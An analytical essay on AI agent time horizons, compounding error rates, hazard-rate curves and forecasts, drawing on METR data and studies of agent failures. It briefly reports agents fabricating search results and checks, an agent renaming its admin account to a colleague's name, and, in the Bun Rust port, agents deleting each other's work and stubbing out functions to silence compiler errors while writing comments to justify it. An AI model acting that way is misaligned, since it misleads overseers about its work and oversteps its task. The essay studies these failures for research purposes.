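Splitting the work also makes an error harder to repair once it gets past the vote, because a call that receives a wrong position has no record of how that position came about. *LEAD* (2026), a study of Towers of Hanoi and a similar puzzle with checkers, uses the same one-move-at-a-time method as a baseline, and its full title refers to breaking the "no-recovery bottleneck" in long reasoning.

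How long the puzzle takes a human depends on the method. Someone who makes one move per second needs 291 hours, but a programmer needs only minutes to write a short program that lists all the moves. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they chose the puzzle to test reliability, not because anyone needs its solution. METR's baseliners can use a computer, so METR's method would probably give this million-step task a length of a few minutes.

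### Errors that stay and errors that get repaired

Real tasks also contain many harmless steps. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner in the company chat where to find a repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent itself.

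One study traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems (programs in which several agents work together) back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. The mistake came at a median of 18% of the way through the run and became visible after a median of another 67% of the run. In 42% of the runs, the mistake was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out.

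When the first mistake in a failed run comes early, the first decisions, such as how to read the task or what to plan, seem to carry more risk than later ones. If a small risk were spread evenly over the run, the first mistake would come about halfway through on average. But agents that have gone wrong often repeat themselves until something stops them, which lengthens the run and makes the mistake appear earlier relative to its length. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

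The agents often had enough information to recover. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully corrected the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false assumption.

The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover, though some do. In most of the 11 runs where human reviewers had blamed an earlier step than Wang and colleagues did, the agents had repaired that earlier error and failed for another reason. The evidence is also weak because a language model, Anthropic's Claude, traced the mistakes, nobody has yet checked a sample by hand, and most of the runs were short attempts to answer questions.

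An agent's error rate per decision (ε) already allows for recovery, and a small calculation shows how much recovery matters. If m is the chance of making a mistake at a decision and ρ is the chance of repairing it in time, then

ε = m(1 − ρ)

The table shows the result for an agent that makes a mistake in 2% of its decisions on tasks where people make one decision every two minutes.

| Chance of repair (ρ) | Effective ε | Decisions at 50% success | Time horizon |
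|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 34 | 69 minutes |
| 50% | 1% | 69 | 2.3 hours |
| 90% | 0.2% | 346 | 11.5 hours |
| 95% | 0.1% | 693 | 23 hours |

An agent that goes from repairing 90% of its mistakes to repairing 95% doubles its horizon, even if it makes just as many mistakes. A longer horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent's first attempts have become more accurate.

Wang and colleagues cite real data from SWE-agent, a 2024 scaffold for programming. GPT-4's edits to a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed attempt. If every edit that never succeeded began with a failed attempt, then about 22% of first attempts failed (22% × 42.8% ≈ 9.5%), and later attempts cut that error rate to 9.5%. These figures describe a model from several generations ago. They also don't show that a failed edit causes the next one to fail, because some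 files may be harder to edit.

Mistakes that produce no error message are harder to repair. According to Wang and colleagues, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools that agents were using. The agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a believable but false value. If agents spot their own mistakes at similar rates, they would leave mistakes with no error message unrepaired at least four times as often as mistakes with one (41% against 9%).

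A mistake may take a while to become fatal, so the risk also depends on how long it goes uncorrected. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, only about 11% of runs survive 100 steps, and more than half of those are contaminated. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, only one contamination in six (5/30) ends in failure. The effective error rate is then 0.5% per step, and about 60% of runs survive 100 steps.

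### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised AI agents that translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the original's size as 535,496 lines, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and for much of the work he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

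Sumner estimates that the port would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. For three to five people working 2,000 hours each, that is 6,000 to 10,000 hours, hundreds of times the 16 hours that METR can still measure reliably. But it is unclear whether METR would count the port as one task. Agents translated the 1,448 files in parallel, and dividing the human time by the number of files gives about four to seven hours per file. The files still had to work together as a single program, so the port was more than a set of 1,448 separate tasks.

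According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took about two days, and none of it worked. Sumner counted about 16,000 compilation errors, or about three per 100 lines of the original code. If each error had ended the task, the agents would have had a 50% chance of getting through about 23 lines. But the compiler listed the errors, and 64 agents working in parallel fixed them.

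Three kinds of checks made most mistakes repairable. The compiler caught some, and Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks, caught others. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the agents could use it unchanged to judge the new code. In two days, the number of failing test files on the build servers fell from 972 to 23. Two other agents also reviewed each change, looking only for faults and without seeing the first agent's reasoning. One reviewer caught code that asked a library to close a connection later but released the connection's memory immediately. That code had compiled and looked plausible.

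Sumner had to choose whether to replace the code piece by piece or all at once, and whether to translate it literally or redesign it. He calls these the "only two big questions", and no compiler or test could have settled them. He chose a literal translation, done all at once, drawing on his experience of porting another program to Zig by hand. He also spent about three hours with Claude working out a guide to translating common patterns, and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. A bad rule in the guide could have put the same fault into hundreds of files.

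During the run, Sumner mostly read the output and changed the agents' instructions. About two minutes into translating all the files, agents that shared a folder began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's work, and he banned those commands. Later, agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, and wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Test runs also filled the disk and crashed the machine several times.

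These mistakes resemble the moves in the Hanoi puzzle on which several votes were wrong at once. Many agents had the same instructions and made the same mistake, so adding more of them would have helped little. Sumner, who had spent five years on the code, supervised the agents from outside the system and helped them recover. Nobody has run the port without him, so it is unknown how many of these problems the agents would have solved alone.

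Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has run on the Rust version since a release of June 17 and that "barely anyone noticed". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) checked his own copy and found a Bun version number newer than any public release, which supports the claim. Any undiscovered errors were not serious enough to stop the program from working.

If we guess from Sumner's account that there were about ten decisions the agents could not repair, the 8,000-hour port had one such decision for every 800 hours of human work. The earlier example of a change that depends on an unwritten convention had one in 100 minutes.

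## Can the shape of the success curve show how many steps a task has?

If every minute of human time contained the same number of equally risky decisions, an agent's success rate would fall exponentially with task length, as Ord proposed in 2025. An exponential curve would not show how many decisions a task has, because the curve depends only on the hazard rate, the product of decisions per minute (r) and the error rate per decision (ε). But a curve of a different shape might show that long tasks contain fewer or more decisions than their length suggests.

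### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

The quickest test compares an agent's 80% horizon with its 50% horizon. A constant hazard rate would make the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was 4 to 6 times shorter. METR's fitted curve gives the horizon for any success rate p as

h_p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, the bracket is 1/4. METR put the average slope on its original suite at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is a β of 0.87 in the formula's natural-log units. Since 4^(1/0.87) is about 5, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon. Compared with an exponential curve that has the same 50% horizon, METR's curve predicts more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

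The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the data and the fitting method. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised steep curves by mistake, which made all the fits slightly too shallow and most 80% horizons too short. A few failures on easy tasks can also raise the ratio a lot. If a curve predicts 99.9% success on some easy tasks and the agent manages only 90%, the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate the failures. METR showed this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, so the ratio dropped from about 10 to about 4. Correcting for noise in the human times instead, without changing any results, lowered the ratio to 6.

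The curve also has only two parameters, so it can't fit its top and bottom separately. METR notes that an agent that improves on tasks it solves 20% of the time can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on easier tasks. The ratio stays above 3.1 after each of these corrections, which is weak evidence against a single constant hazard rate for the whole suite.

### Curves with a changing hazard rate

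Hamilton tested a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull curve:

S = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and κ sets how the hazard rate changes with task length. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is exponential. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out, and if κ is below 1, it falls. Hamilton started from Peto's paradox in biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better error correction. He asked whether larger models similarly become less prone to failure the longer they work.

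κ was below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for the human baseliners. Larger models had a lower hazard rate overall, but κ did not change with model size.

Taken literally, these results would mean that human completion time overstates the number of steps in long tasks. With a κ of 0.7, an eight-hour task has 8^0.7, or about 4.3, times the total risk of a one-hour task. If the error rate per decision is the same in both tasks, the longer one has only about 4.3 times as many error-prone decisions, although it takes a person eight times as long.

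In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that the results had changed his mind and that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with two parameters always fits at least as well as a special case with one. He put κ at around 0.6 for most of the agents. If an agent with a κ of 0.6 and a person with a κ of 0.37 both had a two-hour horizon, the person would be more likely to succeed at an eight-hour task (31% against 20%) but less likely to succeed at a 15-minute one (73% against 82%).

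Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low κ, as people do, because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. Its κ was instead similar to that of other agents. This puzzled him, and he thought it might be due to noise.

The Weibull curve doesn't describe the data better than METR's. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for 7 of 14 models, and his combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. METR later compared about a dozen methods by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every agent, and the Weibull curve did about as well as the rest. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted better than separate ones on almost every measure. Differences in slope between agents are therefore probably mostly noise, so a steeper curve is weak evidence that one agent handles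 long tasks differently from another.

METR's curve also has a falling hazard rate whenever β is 1 or less, so the choice between the two curves hardly affects whether the hazard rate seems to fall. But the choice matters a lot for very short and very long tasks, as the table shows for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
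| Exponential | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| METR's logistic (β = 0.87) | 24 minutes | 36 seconds | 23% |
| Weibull (κ = 0.7) | 24 minutes | 17 seconds | 16% |

The 99% horizon is very sensitive to κ, dropping from 17 seconds to 6 if κ is 0.6. Ord put the Weibull curve's 99% horizon at one twentieth of the logistic curve's. He considered the Weibull slightly more plausible in advance, but thought the larger lesson was that nobody knows the 99% horizons. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks.

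### Easy tasks and hard tasks in one curve

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show that the hazard rate falls during a task, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the hazard rate is constant at 0.2 per hour for half of the tasks of every length and at 2 per hour for the other half. The table gives the agent's success rate on each half and on all tasks together. The last column shows an exponential curve chosen to match the combined success rate at one hour.

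| Task length | Easy half | Hard half | All tasks | Single constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 61% | 78% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 14% | 48% | 48% |
| 4 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | 5% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0.3% |

No task's hazard rate changes, but someone who saw only the combined column would conclude that it falls, from 1.1 per hour at the start to 0.46 after one hour and 0.20 after four. The combined hazard rate falls because the hard tasks fail early, so almost all of the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. At four hours, the combined success rate is more than four times what a single constant hazard rate predicts. A Weibull curve through the combined results at one and four hours has a κ of about 0.5, lower than the values Hamilton found for the best models.

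The example also shows how the curve can mislead about the number of steps. If the agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, the easy tasks have 20 error-prone decisions per hour and the hard tasks have 200. In both halves, a four-hour task has four times as many decisions as a one-hour task. Taken literally, the Weibull curve would imply only twice as many.

A tenfold difference in hazard rates is not extreme for METR's tasks, since success rates of 90% and 10% on two tasks of the same length imply a 22-fold difference. Ord warned in a footnote to his 2025 essay that a constant hazard rate could hold for every task even if it isn't visible in the combined curve. His later post does not return to this point, though a mixture of constant hazard rates would produce the finding that persuaded him, a κ below 1 for every model.

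### What a single curve can rule out

Zhao worked out exactly how much a success curve can show about the hazard rate within a task. In Zhao's model, an agent's chance of completing a particular task on one attempt is

p = exp(−Z·(t/s)^k)

Z is a multiplier for how hard a task is for its length. It can have any distribution across tasks, as long as that distribution is the same at every length. The exponent k describes how the hazard rate changes within a single task, while Hamilton's κ describes the curve for all tasks together. As with κ, the hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1.

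Zhao proved that this model can produce METR's curve with slope β only if k is at least β, and that it can do so for any such k. Mixing tasks of different difficulty makes the combined hazard rate appear to fall faster than it does within each task, so the slope of the combined curve is a lower limit on k. With the average β of 0.87, exactly the same curve could come from a hazard rate within tasks that falls slightly (k = 0.87), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2).

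The same rule applies to Weibull curves, so a κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and widely varying difficulty, then fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted κ was 0.53, although k was 1 for every task.

If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve has a β of 1 or less and is compatible with a constant hazard rate in every task. Most agents meet this condition. If the ratio is higher, β is above 1, and only a hazard rate that rises within tasks could produce the curve.

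### What a second run adds

METR's repeated runs of each task provide information that a single curve lacks. If the runs are independent, the chance that two of them both succeed is p², or exp(−2Z·(t/s)^k). Squaring the probability has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times longer. Averaged over all the tasks of one length, the chance of two successes is therefore

S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k)·t)

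With a constant hazard rate, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same risk of at least one failure as one attempt at an equally hard two-hour task. If k is 2, so that the hazard rate rises, the equivalent task takes 1.4 hours. If k is 0.5, it takes four hours.

In the mixture above, the agent succeeds on both of two attempts at 34% of the one-hour tasks. This matches its success rate on a single attempt at the two-hour tasks, which correctly indicates a constant hazard rate within tasks. If every one-hour task instead had the same 48% chance of success, both attempts would succeed only 23% of the time, about the same as a single attempt at the four-hour tasks. That would indicate that the hazard rate within tasks falls. Two attempts per task therefore distinguish the two cases, even though their success curves are nearly the same between one and four hours.

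Zhao also showed that the method can give the direction of the change without assuming a Weibull curve within tasks. If the average hazard rate since the start of a task never rises, two attempts always match one attempt at a task at least twice as long. A match with a task less than twice as long is therefore evidence against a constant or falling average.

### Results for the older and newer suites

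Zhao applied the method to METR's public data for the older and newer suites, which share 155 tasks and so are not independent tests. For each model, Zhao estimated 1/k, which is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, below 1 if it rises and above 1 if it falls.

No model in either release had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The data therefore provide no evidence that the hazard rate falls within tasks, although Zhao points out that they do not rule out a fall.

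For the strongest models, many intervals were entirely below 1. In the older suite, the estimate for OpenAI's o3 was 0.39, so two attempts at a task matched one attempt at a task only 1.3 times as long. For models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, each cell of the table gives the number whose interval was entirely below 1, followed by the number with enough data.

| Data used | Older suite | Newer suite |
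|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs launched at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The evidence for a rising hazard rate is fairly consistent in the older suite, but in the newer one it depends on how METR obtained the human times. Across all eligible models in the newer suite, the median estimate was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for those with measured times and 0.98 for those with estimated times. Zhao couldn't determine whether the difference comes from the kinds of tasks or from errors in the times. The intervals are also not corrected for the large number of tests.

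Zhao cites another 2026 preprint, by Merlet Echavarría, that supports the same conclusion. Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary horizon. If the hazard rate were constant in every task, it would be four times shorter.

Zhao reports using AI assistants to do much of the derivation and write the code, and personally checking the proofs and results. The mathematics rests mostly on established results from survival analysis, so the assumptions needed to apply it to METR's data are more uncertain.

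### The assumptions behind the estimates

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If runs launched together tend to succeed or fail together, two successes are more common than they would be with independent runs, and the hazard rate seems to rise. Zhao repeated the analysis using only runs launched at different times. Zhao also checked whether runs launched together agreed more often than others and found no overall sign that they did, but the check would usually miss a small effect. For the strongest models, returning the estimates to a constant hazard rate would require an extra correlation between runs of 0.26 to 0.65 in the newer suite and 0.57 to 0.77 in the older one.

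The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that the combined success curve has METR's logistic shape. Both assumptions are doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, and their model lets the spread of difficulty change with task length. When Zhao replaced the logistic curve with a more flexible one, all the intervals included 1 and were too wide to be informative.

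Errors in the human times may have the opposite effect. If METR's recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the estimates of 1/k are too high, and the evidence for a rising hazard rate is stronger than it looks. Zhao's exploratory correction lowered the median estimate for the strongest models from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer suite and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older one.

We can treat k as a description of what happens during a task only if a one-hour task is as risky as the first hour of an eight-hour task of the same relative difficulty. This is the most important assumption, and we can't test it with METR's data, because they never include the same task at two lengths. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person 9 minutes, is not the first part of speeding up a trading program, which takes 8 hours.

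Without this assumption, a k above 1 means only that an agent's risk of failure grows faster than human time from one task to another. Suppose every task depends on a single insight, which an agent either has or lacks, and longer tasks more often require an insight that it lacks. All runs of a task would then have the same result, so two attempts would succeed as often as one. In Zhao's formula, 1/k would be 0, making k infinite. Each task would have only one error-prone decision, so no errors would build up, but k taken literally would imply that the hazard rate rises extremely steeply during each task.

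Nguyen and Fithian found that most sets of METR's repeated runs are all successes or all failures, which is close to this pattern. Zhao concludes that the data are consistent both with a hazard rate that rises within tasks, as it would if errors compounded, and with human time being only a loose measure of a task's difficulty. A better analysis of the same data could not distinguish between these two explanations.

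### Testing the same task at several lengths

To tell these explanations apart, Zhao proposes giving agents the same task at several lengths, for example by cutting a long project off at different points and running the agent many times on each version. Suppose an agent completes the first hour of a four-hour project in 84% of its attempts. It would complete the whole project 50% of the time if the hazard rate were constant, 6% if it rose (k = 2) and 71% if it fell (k = 0.5). Because each project is compared only with itself, a mixture of easy and hard projects could not make the hazard rate appear to fall.

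Researchers could also plant errors early in some runs to see whether the agent repairs them or makes more mistakes because of them. Zhao points to existing experiments that vary the length of a task or score each step, such as Sinha and colleagues' adding task, in which models that didn't reason before answering became less accurate as the run went on. Real projects are harder to shorten, because each shorter version needs its own human completion time and a result that a program can check.

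Such an experiment would show how the hazard rate changes during a project, but the hazard rate would still be the product of r and ε. If it doubled halfway through, the second half might contain twice as many error-prone decisions per minute, or the agent might be twice as likely to get each one wrong. Researchers would have to count the decisions separately to tell which had happened.

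## What does the proxy distort in arguments from compounding reliability?

Small gains in reliability help on long tasks because halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps an agent can complete. Several researchers have used this relationship to explain why horizons grow exponentially, and some expect growth to continue or speed up until agents can automate AI research.

Sinha and colleagues set out the argument in 2025 using the simple compounding formula, with assumptions like those the AI researcher Yann LeCun made in 2023. They point out that compounding, often cited as a reason for pessimism about agents, also magnifies improvements. An agent needs 99.86% accuracy per step for an even chance of completing 512 steps, and 99.93% for 1,024. A test of single steps would show almost no difference between these two agents, although the second can do tasks twice as long.

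*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why the error rate might keep halving. A model's error rate follows a power law, falling as training compute grows, and developers have increased that compute exponentially. The error rate therefore falls exponentially over time, and the horizon, which is inversely proportional to it, rises exponentially. The paper concludes that cheap models will eventually catch up for engineers who check an agent's code every few hours, because the success rate over those hours can't exceed 100%. It also concludes that companies with the most compute will keep their lead among engineers who want the longest possible task at a given success rate, because a larger model always extends that task.

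Kwa and colleagues think AI will probably automate a substantial part of AI research and development once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the time from then until a one-month horizon. Steady gains in reliability would thus make horizons grow exponentially at first and faster later.

### From steps to minutes

METR measures task length in human minutes, but Sinha, Fogelson and their colleagues reason about steps. Sinha and colleagues take METR's seven-month doubling and calculate the accuracy per step that would sustain it. Fogelson and colleagues define the horizon by human completion time, then assume that a task of length n has n steps. Both conversions hold only if the number of error-prone decisions per human minute (r) is the same for tasks of every length.

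Even with a constant r, growth in computing power doesn't seem to fully explain the growth in horizons measured in minutes. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error takes about 90 times as much training compute. To halve the error every seven months, compute would have to grow about 2,200-fold a year. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that training compute doubles every 6 to 10 months, which is 2.3 to 4 times a year. Better algorithms act like extra compute, but they would have to multiply it by more than 500 every year to make up the difference. The estimate of 90 concerns errors in predicting text. METR's horizons must also have grown for other reasons, such as training models to act as agents, letting them reason for longer and improving their recovery from mistakes.

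Fogelson and colleagues also cite an analysis that found a power law directly relating training compute to horizons. This relationship doesn't depend on any assumption about steps, although some of its data points are estimates from benchmark scores.

### Errors that move the date

A constant error in r changes a forecast only slightly. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes and the horizon doubles every 218 days. A one-month horizon, which they set at 167 working hours, is then about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's horizon were really half as long, that would add one doubling, or 0.6 years, to the forecast. A doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

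The effect of familiarity with the code shows how large a constant error might be. Baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own repository. If maintainers' minutes were the right unit, horizons would be 5 to 18 times shorter and would reach one month 1.4 to 2.5 years later. With the 89-day doubling time that METR has measured since 2024, the delay would be 7 to 12 months.

An error that grows with task length is worse, because it changes the growth rate. METR's 2026 note on the limits of its measure argues that even this kind of error would hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But the note also reports METR researcher Tom Cunningham's concern that a systematic error in the estimated human times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have no measured times.

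Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 show how much this could matter. The horizon rose from about one hour to about five in the nine months between them, which is 2.3 doublings, or one every four months. If METR's estimates made Opus 4.5's horizon twice as long as it should be, there were only 1.3 doublings, or one every seven months, the same as the old long-run pace, with no acceleration.

### When decisions do not grow in proportion to minutes

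Suppose the number of error-prone decisions (N) grows as a power of task length:

N = q·t^a

Here q is the number of decisions in a one-minute task. If a is 1, decisions are proportional to minutes. If a is below 1, long tasks have fewer decisions per minute than short ones, perhaps because they contain more repetition. With a constant error rate per decision (ε), the success rate and the horizon are

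S ≈ e^(−εq·t^a)

h ≈ (ln 2/(qε))^(1/a)

Halving ε now multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/a) instead of 2. The table shows the effect on an agent whose horizon must grow from two hours to one month.

| Exponent (a) | Growth in horizon when ε halves | Cut in ε needed to reach one month | Time needed if ε halves every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 22-fold | 31 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 84-fold | 45 months |
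| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 200-fold | 54 months |

Growth stays exponential for any fixed a, but the horizon's doubling time ranges from about five months to more than eight, depending on a. Fogelson and colleagues' conclusion that a longer horizon always rewards more computing power therefore still holds, but any date calculated from error rates is unreliable.

The same problem arises when inferring error rates from horizons. The horizon rose 2.8-fold from o1 to o3, so the error rate per decision fell 2.8-fold if a is 1, 2.1-fold if a is 0.7, and 3.5-fold if a is 1.2.

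The evidence on the exponent a is mixed. Hamilton's curves, read literally, imply an a of roughly 0.7, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curves. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs and found that reliability often fell faster than a constant error rate predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant error rate predicts 33%. These two results imply an a of about 1.2. Three of the ten models still succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks, so a single exponent will not fit all agents.

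An a above 1 could also come from an error rate that rises with task length. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the gap to agents that persist with a wrong idea instead of recovering from it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that make business decisions, whose accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model" rather than a confirmed law. It argues that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and that researchers can't yet predict which. If one derailment decides the outcome, halving the rate of ordinary mistakes may do little to extend the horizon.

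### Fewer errors or fewer decisions

An agent with a 1% error rate and one decision every two minutes has a horizon of 139 minutes. Its developers can double that by halving either the error rate or the number of decisions. They could reduce the number of decisions by, for instance, training the model on the tools the tasks use, so that choices that used to be risky no longer are. METR would measure 277 minutes in both cases, because only the product of the decision rate and the error rate, rε, affects the success rate.

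The difference appears with unfamiliar tools, where the agent with the lower error rate keeps its 277 minutes and the other falls back to 139. The gain from learning a tool is also harder to repeat, since a model can learn each tool only once. Kwa and colleagues consider a similar worry, that training models to act as agents may explain the faster growth since 2024 and could be a one-time boost that ends when developers have made the easy improvements. They still think such training is more likely to speed up growth than to slow it.

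Even for a single model, rε can vary greatly between kinds of work. According to METR's note, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for computer work that relies on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models have poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes, according to the same note.

Chess is an example in the other direction. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, repeats a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or a day. The calculation rests on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to thinking time. Even if it is right, such a horizon would not have shown that those programs could do an hour of office work, and an error rate that halves on software tasks is equally weak evidence about other jobs.

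### Extrapolating to 99%

Many people want to know the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can be expected to complete 99% of the time. With a constant hazard rate, it is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. On METR's curve with its average slope, it is about 200 times shorter. Ho assumed a slope of 1 and got a factor of about 100, which implied a 99% horizon of less than a minute in early 2025, when the 50% horizon was one hour.

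This disagreement shifts forecast dates by only about a year. The 50% horizon is 69 times the 99% horizon under a constant hazard rate and 200 times under METR's curve, or 6.1 and 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the 99% horizon would reach a given length 3.6 years after the 50% horizon in the first case and 4.5 years after it in the second. Ord's rule of thumb for a constant hazard rate is a wait of about one year for 80% reliability, two for 90%, four for 99% and six for 99.9%. The disagreement matters more to someone choosing tasks for an agent today, because a constant hazard rate allows tasks about three times as long as METR's curve does.

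Minutes are also an odd unit for very short horizons, because a task can take any length of time but can't contain a fraction of a decision. If an agent gets one decision in ten wrong, on work where people make one decision every 20 minutes, its 50% horizon is 139 minutes and its 99% horizon is two minutes, in which a person makes a tenth of a decision on average. About nine in ten two-minute tasks contain no error-prone decision, and the agent always succeeds at those. The rest contain one, and the agent fails at 10% of them. The 99% is an average over both kinds of task, and the agent falls short of it on the second kind.

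METR's note gives the example of a benchmark in which 2% of the tasks are broken or unfair. Even a perfect agent could score only 98%, so the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. But according to the note, tasks where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

### A month of work

Forecasters often use a one-month horizon as a milestone. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding and produce value after about a month, though onboarding can take from a few weeks to more than a year. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a project's context as an employee does, and then do work that depends on it.

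Onboarding also makes a month of human work a poor measure of how many decisions a task requires. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate and a 50% horizon of 40 hours on self-contained tasks. Extrapolating to a 167-hour month predicts that it completes 5.5% of month-long tasks. If a person would spend half of that month learning things the agent already knows, only 83.5 hours contain error-prone decisions, and the agent completes 24%. If the agent doesn't know those things and can't find them out, its success rate may be close to zero whatever its horizon.

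METR's note calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" for a related reason. All the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, while most month-long projects involve other people. METR therefore has no tasks that would show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who works alone or only someone who gets regular feedback from a manager. This matters for compounding because a manager who catches mistakes every week prevents most of them from ruining the project, so an agent with weekly feedback could finish projects much longer than its own horizon.

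### Can a horizon be unlimited?

If an AI has a constant error rate per decision, its time horizon is finite, but Kwa and colleagues argue that a general AI would have an infinite time horizon. They add that this would not make it arbitrarily capable, since it would only need to match people on tasks of every length.

An infinite horizon is possible if the risk shrinks fast enough as a task goes on. Suppose an agent gets through its first thousand decisions 82% of the time, and each further thousand carries half the risk of the thousand before. It then gets through the second thousand 90% of the time and the third 95%. Its chance of completing the whole task never falls below 67%, however long the task is, so its 50% horizon is infinite.

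However, a falling hazard rate alone does not explain how people finish very long projects. In a Weibull curve with the κ of 0.37 that Hamilton found for people, the hazard rate falls steeply, but someone with a two-hour horizon would still complete a year-long project only about once in 7,500 attempts. People succeed more often than that, probably because they get feedback and repair their mistakes, so METR's human data are a poor guide to very long tasks.

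Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that repair already has this effect in some software work. When a program can check a large project's results, an agent can keep testing its output and fix the mistakes it finds. It can also have several AIs write the tests, so that one bad test does not spoil the result. The post argues that sufficiently general recovery allows an infinite horizon, and that 50% horizons on such tasks are already growing faster than exponentially. It adds that models do worse on work that needs judgment and have trouble recognising their own mistakes.

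If an agent can repair almost everything, the number of fatal decisions hardly grows with the length of the project, and the exponent a in N = q·t^a is close to zero. In the port of Bun, perhaps ten decisions in 8,000 hours of human work were beyond the agents' repair. With an a of 0.2, halving the error rate multiplies the horizon by 32, and with an a of 0.1 by about 1,000. The horizon can therefore jump from hours to years while the error rate improves only slightly, because of the structure of the work. Tasks that a program can't check would show no such jump.

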